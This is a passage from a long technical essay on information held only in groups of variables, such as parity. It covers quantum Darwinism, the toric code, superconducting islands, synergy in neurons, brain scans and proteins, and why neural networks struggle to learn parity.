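At time 0.5, in the simulation's units, the spins had barely interacted with the qubit, and the plot was a low straight line. By time 2 the environment as a whole had become strongly correlated with the qubit, but the plot was still nearly straight, so small fragments revealed little. At time 10 the plot had a clear plateau, and the first few spins gave almost all the ordinary information about the qubit. Then the weak forces among the spins began to matter, and by time 150 they had destroyed the plateau.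 By time 500 the plot had the step shape of a random state.

At the end, the whole environment had as much information about the qubit as when the copies existed, but the information had moved from individual spins into the correlations between them. Riedel and colleagues compare this to asking whether two playing cards have the same suit, which nobody can answer by looking at one card. They also prove that, for a very large environment, fragments smaller than half end up with no information about the qubit.

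How long the copies last depends on how strongly the parts of the environment interact. Photons hardly affect one another, so light that has bounced off an object can preserve copies indefinitely, while molecules in a dense gas collide constantly and lose them. In Riedel and colleagues' examples, a large molecule in a beam of light leaves many copies of its position, but a lone argon atom in dense nitrogen doesn't. If interactions within the environment mix the information as fast as it is copied, redundancy never develops.

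The change from one behaviour to the other can be abrupt, like the freezing of water. *Solvable model of quantum Darwinism-encoding transitions* (2023) describes one phase in which an arbitrarily small fraction of the output reveals a bit and another in which this is impossible. Ferté and Cao (2023), in *Quantum Darwinism-encoding transitions on expanding trees*, found the same two phases in a broader model, where one parameter controls how strongly a measuring device scrambles the signal it is copying. They also found a phase between these two in which a fragment reveals part of the bit and a bigger fragment reveals no more. Ferté and Cao expect copying in familiar settings such as laboratory instruments, and scrambling in isolated systems with strong interactions, such as some materials at low temperatures.

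Experiments on copying are still small. In *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025) used two qubits as the object and between two and ten as its environment. As the environment grew, its measured state increasingly singled out one of two definite states of the object. They measured the mutual information itself in a smaller run with nine qubits, where it levelled off as the theory predicts.

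### A bit that no small patch reveals

Some physical systems store a parity in a stable, readable form. The best-known theoretical example is the *toric code*, which Alexei Kitaev proposed in 1997 as a way to protect quantum information. It uses only interactions among four neighbouring qubits, so it satisfies both restrictions that made parity look unlikely.

The qubits are on the edges of a square grid that wraps around in both directions, like the surface of a doughnut. A grid of 10 by 10 squares has 200 edges. One set of forces favours an even number of 1s around each square. A second set puts the qubits into an equal quantum combination of many patterns that obey this rule. The code can store two qubits, but one ordinary bit is enough to show how it works. The stored bit is the parity of the qubits on the ten horizontal edges in any row.

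Every row has the same parity. Each of the ten squares between two neighbouring rows has an even number of 1s around it, so the sum of these ten counts is even. Each vertical edge belongs to two of the squares and is counted twice, so the vertical edges contribute an even number to the sum. The two rows must therefore together have an even number of 1s, which means their parities are equal.

The stored bit can't be read from a small patch. Flipping the horizontal edges in a single column, one in each row, changes the parity of every row. It also flips two edges of every square in that column, so each square keeps its even count. So each pattern for a stored 0 has a partner for a stored 1 that differs only along one line, and that line can always bend around a patch that doesn't encircle the doughnut. The same patterns therefore appear in the patch with the same probabilities, whether the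 stored bit is 0 or 1.

The redundancy conditions describe this system surprisingly well if we choose the right parts. Suppose each part is the ten horizontal edges of one row, measured by someone who doesn't know the stored bit. The parity of each row determines the bit. Given the bit, each row is equally likely to show any pattern with the right parity, whatever the other rows show, because the vertical edges can always compensate for any differences between rows. The stored bit is therefore an exact natural latent over all ten rows, whereas a plain parity constraint allowed one for two chunks but not for three. But if the parts are single qubits or small patches, no part contains the bit.

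The code also avoids much of the noise problem calculated earlier. With 1% of the qubits flipped, the parity of a single row of a thousand edges would be useless. But each flip leaves an odd count in the squares on either side of it, so checking the squares shows roughly where the flips occurred and allows them to be reversed. On a large grid with perfect checks, this works as long as fewer than about 11% of the qubits have flipped. Without the checks, at any temperature above absolute zero, the odd squares move randomly around the grid until their paths encircle it and change the stored bit.

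In 2021, researchers at Google and several universities prepared a flat version of the toric code state on 31 superconducting qubits, but they had to assemble it gate by gate.

### One electron too many

Whether a piece of metal has an even or odd number of electrons can affect its energy, without anyone designing a code. In a superconductor, electrons bind into pairs, and breaking a pair takes energy. A small isolated piece, or *island*, can pair all its electrons if their number is even. If the number is odd, one electron is left over, which raises the energy by an amount called the gap. *Parity Fluctuations Between Coulomb Blockaded Superconducting Islands* points out that at absolute zero this difference is the same however many electrons the island contains. The pairing involves two electrons at a time, but the resulting energy depends on the parity of the total number.

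A group at Saclay measured the effect in 1993, in an experiment reproduced in *Quantum Nano-Electronics Part 2* (Courtois, 2021). Their aluminium island was 2.2 micrometres long, 0.1 wide and 0.03 thick, and held about a billion conduction electrons. A thin barrier separated it from a wire of ordinary metal, and single electrons could pass through. The group changed the voltage on a nearby electrode to draw electrons onto the island one at a time, and tracked the charge with a sensitive meter.

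When a 1-tesla magnetic field suppressed the superconductivity, each new electron required the same increase in voltage. Without the field, at 0.025 degrees above absolute zero, the island held an even number of electrons over wider voltage ranges than an odd number. The difference in width gives the energy difference between even and odd. The best-fit gap was 195 millionths of an electronvolt, close to the group's separate estimate of 180 ± 10 from the meter. In *Two-electron quantization of the charge on a superconductor*, Lafarge, Joyez and colleagues reported a related experiment in which the charge rose strictly two electrons at a time until heat or a magnetic field split the steps into single-electron steps.

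The effect is delicate. The same group's earlier experiments had shown no difference between even and odd, and they blamed a few stray unpaired electrons, which the ordinary metal lead now drained away. Warmth also removes it, since an unpaired electron has many states to choose from, and this freedom offsets its energy cost. The difference in free energy is about

Δ − kT ln N,

where Δ is the gap, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and N is the effective number of states. For typical aluminium islands N is around 10,000, according to *Even-odd effect in the thermopower and strongly enhanced thermoelectric efficiency* (2011), so with the measured gap the difference disappears at about 0.25 degrees above absolute zero. The 1993 results agreed well with the theory above 0.05 degrees. Below that they departed from it, which the group explained by an extra energy level inside the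 gap.

Most of what happens inside the island rearranges electrons without changing their number. The parity changes only when an unpaired electron enters or leaves. The noise formula therefore doesn't apply here, although it would make the parity of a billion independently flipping bits practically impossible to recover.

### Reading the parity of two dots

A more recent experiment closely resembles the two coins behind the screen. In *Single-shot parity readout of a minimal Kitaev chain*, van Loo, Zatelli and colleagues (2025) joined two quantum dots through a superconductor. A quantum dot is a tiny region that can hold an electron, so each dot could be empty or full. In the even state, the dots are in an equal quantum combination of both empty and both full. In the odd state, they are in an equal combination of only the left full and only the right full. Either way, each dot is full half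 the time, so its average charge does not reveal the parity.

The group attached two sensors. One measured the charge on the right-hand dot, and the other sent a radio signal through the superconductor, which acts on both dots together. In the even state, this signal drives pairs of electrons back and forth between the dots and the superconductor, and the moving charge changes the reflected signal. In the odd state, the electron moves only from dot to dot, so no charge enters or leaves the superconductor and the reflected signal does not change in this way.

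The radio signal showed the parity switching at random, on average every 1.85 milliseconds. A reading took 0.15 milliseconds and was wrong about 6% of the time. At the balanced setting, the charge sensor detected none of the switching, and the correlation between the two sensors' signals was 0.03. When van Loo and colleagues changed the energy of the left dot, the two parities no longer gave the right dot the same charge. The charge sensor could then detect the switching too, and the correlation rose to 0.85. The parity was hidden from a single dot only at a carefully tuned setting. Longer chains should hide it more robustly, because the effect of imperfect tuning falls exponentially with length.

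Later devices keep their parity for longer. *Coherent parity oscillations in coupled minimal Kitaev chains* (2026) reports readings that took 0.5 milliseconds, in a device whose shortest parity lifetime was at least 8 milliseconds. *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs--Pb Tetron Device* (2026) reports a lifetime of 22 seconds, more than a thousand times longer than in the earlier devices it cites. The paper attributes the improvement to replacing aluminium with lead, whose gap is about four times as large, so that stray energy breaks fewer pairs. However, *1 minute parity lifetime of a NbTiN Cooper-pair transistor* (2015) had already reported a lifetime of one minute in a different kind of device.

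### Rare or unreadable?

Information that exists only in large groups of particles is common in physics. Nearly all possible quantum states of a large system contain it, and so does any isolated gas that has had time to mix. The arguments from low-order forces and from noise show only that a particular parity constraint on a chosen large set of variables is unlikely to arise directly, or to survive in a system that isn't isolated.

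Cases where an observer can read the parity are much rarer. In the scrambled coins, an observer would have to find the right group among 10³⁰ and then examine every coin in it. On the superconducting island, an insulating barrier separates the electrons to be counted from the rest, pairing protects the parity from most disturbances, and a single meter responds to the total charge. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 relied on similar design features and on temperatures close to absolute zero.

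For a gas, then, a theory that gives the temperature and leaves out the many-particle correlations loses nothing an observer could use. On the island, however, the parity is useful to an observer because it affects how much voltage it takes to add the next electron. A redundancy-based definition that takes single electrons as its parts would miss the parity at first but find it easily once the meter had sent its reading to an amplifier, a screen and a computer file.

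## How much do high-order interactions explain in living systems?

Brains and proteins are far warmer and noisier than a superconducting island, but evolution has shaped them to process signals and carry out functions, so they could contain high-order structure that ordinary matter lacks. Biologists have looked for it in groups of neurons, in whole brains and in the effects of mutations, and their results seem to conflict. Relations between pairs of neurons often explain nearly everything, yet researchers analysing brain scans report synergy across much of the cortex. Part of the conflict arises because "high-order" can describe either how a system works or what its data look like.

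### Mechanism and behaviour

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2022) distinguish two meanings of "high-order" in *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems*. A high-order mechanism is a rule by which three or more parts act on one another as a group. High-order behaviour is a pattern in the resulting data, such as synergy, that belongs to the whole and not to its parts. High-order behaviour can occur without a high-order mechanism.

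Their example is three spins, tiny magnets that can each point up or down, where every pair tends to point in opposite directions. At least two of the three must point the same way, so the three tendencies can't all be met at once. Physicists call such a system *frustrated*.

At very low temperatures, the two states in which all three spins match almost never occur, and the other six are equally likely. The spins' joint entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, so the total correlation is 0.415 bits. Any two spins match a third of the time and share 0.082 bits, so the three pairs total only 0.245 bits. The O-information is −0.17 bits, which indicates synergy, even though every force acts between just two spins.

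This synergy still differs from that of a parity constraint. Each pair of spins matches a third of the time, so the average number of matching pairs is one. Any arrangement of three spins has either one matching pair or three, so the three spins never all match. The pairwise statistics alone thus rule out the same two states as the full distribution. As Pérez-Reche notes, the most random distribution with these pairwise statistics reproduces the system exactly. For three bits under a parity constraint, the corresponding distribution is that of three independent fair coins. A system can therefore have synergy without having a high-order interaction, meaning a dependence that can't be built from dependences among fewer variables.

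Caprioglio, Mediano and Berthouze (2025) proved in *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* that synergy outweighs redundancy among weakly correlated variables with a joint bell-curve distribution if, in every group of three variables, the product of the three correlations is negative. Synergy can also outweigh redundancy when some correlations are zero. For example, if A and B are uncorrelated and C has a correlation of 0.6 with each, the O-information is −0.27 bits. C behaves like a noisy sum of A and B, so learning C makes A and B dependent, much as the announcement did for the two hidden coins.

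Group mechanisms can leave a stronger synergistic signature. Robiglio, Neri and colleagues (2024), in *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems*, simulated a social contagion among 200 people. Each person could catch it from a single infected contact, or from a group of three in which the other two members were both infected. They compared these groups with sets of three people connected only in pairs.

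As group transmission became stronger, the real groups became significantly more synergistic than the other triples. A measure that added up the information flowing between pairs barely distinguished them. But the difference in synergy appeared only for some settings. In a second model, made of spins, it vanished once pairwise forces were strong enough to align most of the spins. Triples without a group mechanism also showed some synergy in both models, so finding synergy in a set of neurons does not establish that they interact as a group.

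### Do pairs of neurons explain the group?

A *pairwise maximum-entropy model* is a test for high-order interactions. A researcher measures how often each cell fires and how strongly each pair of cells is correlated. Many distributions fit those measurements, and the model is the one with the greatest entropy, because it adds no structure beyond what the measurements require. Writing σᵢ = +1 if cell i fires and −1 if it is silent, the model has the form

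P(σ) = (1/Z) exp(Σ hᵢσᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ),

where the second sum runs over pairs and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numbers hᵢ and Jᵢⱼ are adjusted until the model matches the measured rates and correlations. Its energy function has degree 2, like many of those in physics.

The test compares three entropies. S₁ is the entropy the cells would have if they fired independently at their measured rates, S₂ is that of the pairwise model, and S is the true joint entropy. The share of the total correlation that pairs explain is

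(S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ − S).

This share is 100% for the frustrated spins and 0% for three or more bits under a parity constraint.

In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues (2006) recorded 40 cells in a salamander retina for about an hour while showing it films of natural scenes. They divided the recording into windows of 20 milliseconds and noted which cells fired in each. Nine in ten pairs had a correlation between −0.02 and 0.1, so the cells looked almost independent. But ten cells fired in the same window several times a minute, whereas independent cells would have done so once every three weeks.

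For a group of ten cells, the pairwise model has 55 adjustable numbers, while a full description of all the firing patterns needs 1,023. The pairwise model captured about 90% of the total correlation. Schneidman and colleagues found similar results in guinea pig retina and in cultured cortical neurons. About 40% of the triangles in the fitted models were frustrated, so a network that a pairwise model describes well may still contain synergy.

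The same study also tested something close to the mediation condition. If the film were a good latent for the cells, the cells would fire independently given what was on the screen. A model built on that assumption captured less of the correlation than the pairwise model in 232 of 250 groups, although it used about 10,000 parameters. The film leaves much of the cells' dependence unexplained, even though it is an obvious candidate for a latent because the cells are responding to it.

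### Why ten cells can mislead

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, showed that a pairwise model will fit almost any small group of cells that rarely fire. In most time windows, at most one cell fires. Two cells seldom fire together, and three do so far less often, so an interaction among three cells has little effect on the data. For example, if each of three independent cells fires in 2% of windows, all three fire together in 8 windows out of a million. An interaction that made this ten times as common would change fewer than one window in 10,000.

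They proved that the share of correlation the pairwise model misses is approximately

c (N − 2) r,

where N is the number of cells, r is the average probability that a cell fires in a window, and c depends on how pairs and triples of cells are correlated. The formula holds when Nr, the average number of spikes per window in the whole group, is well below 1. In that range the error grows steadily with N whatever the true distribution is, so a good fit gives no information about larger groups. Beyond it, the error might level off or keep growing.

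Schneidman and colleagues' groups averaged 0.35 spikes per window. At that rate, a group would need about 29 cells to reach one spike per window, and a convincing test would need considerably more. Shorter windows make the pairwise model look better because r falls, but they also make neighbouring windows dependent on each other, and the model does not include this dependence. Roudi and colleagues made an exception for a recording of primate retina in which each cell interacted only with its immediate neighbours. A small sample may be representative there because the number of neighbours stays the same as the population grows.

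Experiments with more cells confirmed part of the warning. According to Pérez-Reche, pairwise models systematically fail as the population grows, and researchers have to add high-order constraints such as the distribution of the total number of active cells.

But a system can need a high-order term even when its parts carry the relevant information individually. For four flips of the coin of unknown bias, the most random distribution with the right pairwise statistics doesn't quite match the flips, so an exact description needs a small four-way term. Yet the bias is an approximate natural latent over a long run of flips. A changing level of excitation shared by many neurons could play the same role. The number of active cells is also much easier to estimate from a sample than its parity. The failure of pairwise models in large populations is therefore weak evidence for parity-like structure.

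A good pairwise fit is weak evidence about mechanism. *On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (2015) finds that pairwise models approximate strongly coupled random networks surprisingly well, and suggests that their success in biology may not depend on anything special about living systems.

*Hypergraph reconstruction from dynamics* (2025) gives a very different figure. It uses electrical recordings from the scalps of 109 people to reconstruct how seven brain regions influence one another, and attributes more than 60% of the dynamics to terms that involve more than two regions. This figure concerns how activity changes over time, while the retinal results concern how often each pattern occurs, so the two do not conflict. Some of the high-order terms may also come from the choice of variables. Ignoring a variable can create such terms among the rest, as it did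 for the binary adder, and a seven-variable description of the brain leaves out nearly all of its variables.

### Synergy in brain scans

Animals can use synergy to perceive depth by comparing the images from their two eyes. Closing one eye removes most of this sense of depth, but colour is still visible because either eye can detect it. *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a similar division of the signals between brain regions into redundant and synergistic parts.

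They analysed functional MRI scans of 100 people at rest. These scans track blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. For each pair among 232 brain regions, they measured how much information the current signals give about the later ones, and separated the redundant part of that information from the synergistic part. They then ranked the regions by each quantity and subtracted one rank from the other.

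Brain regions for sensation and movement ranked relatively high for redundancy, while regions that combine many kinds of input, including much of the frontal and parietal cortex, ranked relatively high for synergy. A comparison with thousands of published scans linked the high-redundancy regions to seeing, hearing and motion, and the high-synergy regions to memory, social thinking and cognitive control. Synergy also made up a larger share of total information flow in humans than in macaques, while redundancy's share was the same in both.

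Luppi and colleagues checked that the pattern was not a by-product of redundancy. When they replaced the synergy ranks with random ones that had the same negative correlation with redundancy, the links to brain anatomy and function disappeared. Still, a difference in ranks does not measure how many bits are synergistic, because some region will rank highest for synergy even if the total amount is tiny. Since the analysis considers two regions at a time, it also cannot detect information that only a large group of regions holds.

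In *Partial entropy decomposition reveals higher-order structures in human brain activity*, Varley, Pope and colleagues (2023) studied groups of three and four brain regions. They combined scans from 95 people, recorded whether each of 200 regions was above or below its average at each moment, and divided the entropy of every group of three into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. The average correlation between the regions in a group predicted the group's redundancy almost perfectly (coefficient 0.999) but was nearly unrelated to its synergy (−0.05).

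The measure counts what separate observers would all know, so it assigns shared entropy even to independent variables, as in the earlier example of two observers with a coin each. For three independent fair coins, the paper's definitions give 0.19 bits of redundant structure and 0.42 bits of synergistic structure. In the scan analyzed moment by moment, synergistic structure always exceeded redundant structure, but it also does so for three independent coins.

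The comparison with random data is more informative. Varley and colleagues generated a million groups of three from a maximum-entropy null model and kept only the real groups with more synergy than every random one. Of the 1,313,400 possible groups, 3,746 (0.3%) passed, whereas only one or two would be expected to pass by chance. These groups were concentrated in much the same regions that Luppi and colleagues had found with a different method, which makes the broad pattern more credible. But they were less consistent from person to person than the redundant groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement between each person's division of the brain into communities and the overall division was 0.52 for redundant communities and 0.10 for synergistic ones.

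### What the choice of measure changes

Of the groups in which Varley and colleagues found more synergy than redundancy, 61.7% had positive O-information, which normally indicates more redundancy than synergy. They attribute this to the O-information counting one synergistic term as redundancy. But their own measure classes three independent coins as dominated by synergy, while the O-information of the coins is zero. Their measure can therefore class a group with a little ordinary redundancy as synergistic when the O-information classes it as redundant. The number of synergistic groups found in a brain scan depends heavily on which measure is used.

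The O-information also has limits in practice. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* (2023) uses it to find sets of regions whose synergy doesn't appear in the usual maps of pairwise connections. But Caprioglio and colleagues found that pairwise correlations do predict such synergy when their signs are included. They scored sets of regions by how frustrated their correlations were, and every set with a positive score was dominated by synergy.

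Researchers usually estimate the O-information of brain scans with a Gaussian model, which contains only averages, variances and pairwise correlations. Any synergy in such a model comes from the pattern of those correlations, as it does for the frustrated spins. If three regions obeyed a parity constraint, their pairwise correlations would be zero, so they would be independent in the model and their estimated O-information would be zero. This method can therefore find synergy throughout the cortex without detecting any high-order interactions, and it could miss a strong one.

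The type of recording also matters. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* (2024) reports recordings from electrodes on the brains of five marmosets as they listened to sequences of sounds with occasional surprises. The signals carried synergistic information about the surprises even in low-level auditory cortex, the kind of region that ranked high for redundancy in resting people. The two results could both be right, because the marmoset experiment used a different species, task and time scale, and measured information about a specific target. *Beyond Pairwise Interactions* (Santoro, Neri and colleagues, 2025) made the first large comparison of high-order measures on the same brain scans, from 100 people, and found that the measures fall into distinct families. A claim that a region is synergistic therefore means little unless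 it specifies the measure and the target.

### How mutations combine

Geneticists can look for high-order interactions more cleanly, because they can make the combinations of mutations themselves. *Epistasis* means that the effect of one mutation depends on which other mutations are present. It is second-order if a mutation's effect depends on one other mutation, and third-order if the interaction between two mutations depends on a third. According to *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* (2024), strong high-order effects could make it difficult to predict what a protein does from its sequence, and might prevent evolution from reaching many good versions of the protein.

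Some apparent epistasis comes from the scale of measurement. If each of three mutations halves a protein's brightness, all three together reduce it to an eighth. The mutations interact on a linear scale, because each removes less light when the others are present, but their effects add up on a logarithmic scale.

The amount of high-order epistasis also depends on the point of comparison. Suppose a protein works only if it has three particular mutations. Compared with the original protein, no single mutation or pair has any effect, so the whole effect is third-order. But if each effect is averaged over all eight combinations of the mutations, single mutations explain 43% of the variance in function, pairwise interactions another 43%, and the three-way interaction only 14%.

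In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) argue that many earlier estimates of high-order epistasis were too high because they measured effects from one reference sequence. A third-order effect calculated this way combines eight measurements, so its random error is 2.8 times that of a single measurement. A tenth-order effect combines 1,024 measurements and has 32 times the error, and this error can look like pervasive high-order epistasis. Park and colleagues instead averaged over all sequences and allowed for a simple nonlinear scale. In 20 datasets, single and pairwise effects explained a median of 96% of the variance and at least 92% in every case, leaving at most 8% for third-order and higher terms.

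In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) replied that the new method is mathematically equivalent to the least-squares fits many of the original researchers had used. Changing the reference changes the coefficients but not the fitted values. On their account, the two sides had the same landscapes but interpreted the coefficients differently.

For the protein that needs three mutations, a pairwise model fitted to all eight combinations predicts 0.875 for the working version, close to its true value of 1. But someone who had measured only the original protein and its single and double mutants would predict 0. A pairwise model can therefore explain a high share of the variance even when measurements of simpler mutants don't predict more complicated ones.

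The variance is the right figure for assessing parity. If a protein worked only when it had an even number of some set of three or more mutations, single and pairwise effects would explain none of the variance when averaged over all combinations. The results of Park and colleagues indicate that such rules could play at most a very small role among the sites they analysed.

Experiments that test every combination of a set of mutations do find some high-order effects. *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein* (2019) tested all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations that separate two fluorescent proteins. It found many high-order interactions, but these were a very small fraction of the possible ones. It also counted how often mutations occurred together in 2,032 of the brightest variants, and these counts closely matched the single and pairwise effects from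 the full experiment. Results for the ancient transcription factor were similar, with many pairwise effects and a tiny role for higher orders.

### What the samples could have missed

An hour of the retinal recording contains 180,000 windows of 20 milliseconds. If each cell fires in 3.5% of them, chance alone makes two particular cells fire together about 220 times, three about 8 times and four about 0.3 times. A researcher can therefore estimate pairwise correlations well, but has almost no data on what happens when four particular cells fire at once.

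The number of possible groups also grows with group size. A hundred cells form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Even a test with a false-alarm rate of one in a million would wrongly flag about 75 of those groups of five, so careless studies mistake noise for high-order interactions. Pérez-Reche notes that the data needed to estimate high-order dependence grow exponentially with its order. When a pairwise model and a more complex model fit equally well, researchers choose the pairwise model by default. Careful studies will therefore tend to miss real high-order interactions.

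Each study could also detect interactions only up to a certain order. A parity constraint on eleven cells has no effect on any group of ten, so the retinal experiment could not have detected it however long it ran. Varley and colleagues could not have found one involving more than four regions, and the protein experiments cover only the mutated sites. Noise is an independent reason to doubt that large parity constraints survive in living tissue, but these data don't test for them.

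Within those limits, the evidence suggests that high-order interactions are rare. In small groups of retinal cells, interactions beyond pairs account for about a tenth of the correlation, and they need not resemble parity. In the proteins, they account for a few per cent of the variance. The brain scans show more synergy, but much of it may come from pairwise correlations with conflicting signs.

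Redundancy-based abstractions can fail even when high-order interactions are weak. The three frustrated spins have only pairwise forces, and their pairwise statistics determine their full joint distribution. But any two spins can take every combination of values, so, as with parity bits, only a constant latent is redundant in the strict sense. That constant leaves all 0.415 bits of their correlation unexplained. If frustration is as common in neural tissue as Schneidman and colleagues' fitted models suggest, it may cause problems for the theory more often than parity does.

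## Can learners find parity, and do minds use concepts of this kind?

Biologists could overlook a parity constraint among neurons partly because there are so many groups of neurons to check. A brain or an artificial network that had to learn such a rule from experience would face a similar search. Suppose a lamp is connected to ten of thirty switches and lights when an odd number of those ten are on. A learner sees the switches in random positions and whether the lamp is lit, and has to work out which of about 30 million possible sets of ten controls it.

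Someone who has found nine of the ten switches predicts the lamp correctly only half the time, no better than someone who has found none, because the missing switch is on half the time and reverses the answer whenever it is. With parity, accuracy stays at 50% until the whole set is right. If the lamp instead lit when most of the ten were on, each correct switch would improve the predictions, and the learner could find the switches one by one.

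### Learning from averages

Many learning methods use data only through averages. Michael Kearns gave a general account of these methods in 1998, now called the *statistical query* model. The learner sees only averages, not individual examples. It can ask, for instance, how often the lamp is lit while switches 3 and 7 are both on, and it receives an answer accurate to within some tolerance.

For parity, almost any such question has the same answer whichever set is the right one. The parities of two different sets of random bits are uncorrelated, so the squares of a question's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1. With a tolerance of one in a thousand, at most a million sets could shift the answer noticeably. A hundred bits have about 10³⁰ subsets, so a learner that rules out a million per question may need around 10²⁴ questions. By contrast, each individual example rules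 out about half of the remaining subsets, so little more than a hundred examples contain enough information to identify the right one.

Neural networks usually learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights in the direction that most reduces its average error. That direction is the gradient. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that it barely depends on which parity the network is supposed to learn. For a random parity of d bits, the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most

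G²/2ᵈ,

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For 30 bits, 2ᵈ is about a billion. They also trained networks that were large enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the inputs grew longer, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance.

The theorem is about the parity of a randomly chosen set of bits. If the set is known in advance, for example if it contains every bit, a network that reads the bits one at a time can learn to track the parity. The theorem also concerns averages over all possible inputs, whereas in practice gradients are often computed from a few examples at a time. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. So the theorem is strong evidence about ordinary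 training, but it doesn't prove that every gradient-based method fails.

A parity constraint has no separate output to predict, such as a lamp, but it is no easier to find. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) takes n pairs of bits, imposes even parity on a set with one bit from each pair, and shows that deciding whether such a constraint is present takes roughly 2ⁿ statistical queries. The paper concludes that a network would also struggle to learn a parity constraint on all of its bits, but this assumes that a network with random starting weights finds every version of the constraint equally hard. A person who thought of counting the ones would notice the constraint on all the bits after seeing a few dozen strings.

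### Solving for the rule

A learner that can compare individual examples has a much faster method. If we XOR two inputs bit by bit and XOR their answers, we get another correct example of the same rule. *Gaussian elimination*, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, uses such combinations to isolate one bit at a time. Here is a case with three bits, where A, B and C are the original examples.

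| Example | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 1 |
| B | 011 | 1 |
| C | 111 | 0 |
| A and C combined | 001 | 1 |
| That result combined with B | 010 | 0 |
| That result combined with A | 100 | 1 |

The last three rows show that the third bit matters, the second doesn't, and the first does. The hidden rule is therefore the XOR of the first and third bits. Kim and Suzuki (2024) note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that, for d bits, the number of examples this method needs is proportional to d and the number of steps to d³. A computer could find the rule for a hundred switches in a fraction of a second.

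Wrong answers ruin this method because errors accumulate as examples are combined. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the XOR of 50 answers has a correlation of only about 0.00001 with the correct value.

A learner could repeatedly choose 100 independent examples, solve for the rule, and test it on fresh data, where the right rule would predict 90% of the answers. But solving gives the right rule only if all 100 answers are correct, which happens about once in 38,000 tries. For 1,000 bits, the learner would need more than 10⁴⁵ tries.

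### Noisy parity at the end of 2026

The best known algorithms do better than this but are still impractical for long inputs. An algorithm by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman collects so many examples that small groups of inputs cancel out, which limits the build-up of errors. According to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026), it needs 2^O(n/log n) examples for n bits. A later version by Vadim Lyubashevsky needs slightly more than n examples but takes 2^O(n/log log n) steps. Both exponential bounds grow more slowly than 2ⁿ and much faster than any fixed power of n.

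Knowing that only k of the n bits matter helps, since the learner can try every set of k bits, of which there are about nᵏ/k!. Finding three relevant bits among 1,000 means checking 166 million sets, which is easy for a computer, but finding ten means checking 2.6 × 10²³. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that, for noisy data, no known algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than k.

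*A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy $k$-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies a version of the problem in which only k of the n switches are on in each example, while any number of the switches may matter. The task is to tell whether the lamp follows a noisy parity rule or is random. With 1,000 switches, six on at a time, and an error rate of 0.6%, an earlier method needs more than 5 million examples, ignoring constant factors, and Bangachev's improvement needs about a million. In principle 2,000 examples contain enough information, but it is still unknown whether any fast method works with between 2,000 and a million. Bangachev notes that two standard tools for predicting hardness give wrong answers about this problem because they don't account for what Gaussian elimination can do.

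Other famous hardness assumptions failed in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, requires exponential time in the worst case. A month later, Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) described a quantum algorithm that an AI had found for structured versions of *learning with errors*, a relative of noisy parity that allows more values than 0 and 1.

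Neither result gives a fast algorithm for noisy parity, which already had a 2^o(n)-time algorithm. Researchers still rely on the problem being hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), for example, assumes that no efficient algorithm recovers the hidden set. But nobody has proved this, and the events of that autumn are a reason to be less confident in it.

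### Small parities that networks do learn

Ordinary training can find the relevant bits when there are few of them. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained fifteen kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, every kind reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its trials.

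This is consistent with the theorem about gradients. There are 27,405 ways to choose four bits out of thirty, so the gradient varies far more between targets than it would with a billion candidates. For most networks, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. None of a million trials succeeded almost immediately, as a blind search sometimes would, which suggests that training was not just a blind search that eventually succeeded by chance.

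Barak and colleagues instead attribute the success to a small difference in the average gradient between relevant and irrelevant bits. Training gradually amplifies this difference long before the predictions improve, but the signal weakens quickly as the number of relevant bits grows. Learning time also grew faster than expected as inputs got longer.

### Worked steps

A large parity becomes easy to learn if the training data include partial results. Kim and Suzuki arranged the relevant bits in a tree. Each pair of bits is combined by XOR, and the results are paired and combined in the same way until one bit remains. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, learns to produce these intermediate bits before the final answer. Writing out intermediate steps is called *chain of thought*.

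There are 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 32 relevant bits from 64 inputs. But each first-round result depends on only two inputs, and there are just 2,016 pairs. The parity of the right pair always matches the intermediate bit, while that of a wrong pair matches about half the time, so averaging over examples is now enough to find the right pair. Kim and Suzuki proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if it is given the correct earlier steps during training.

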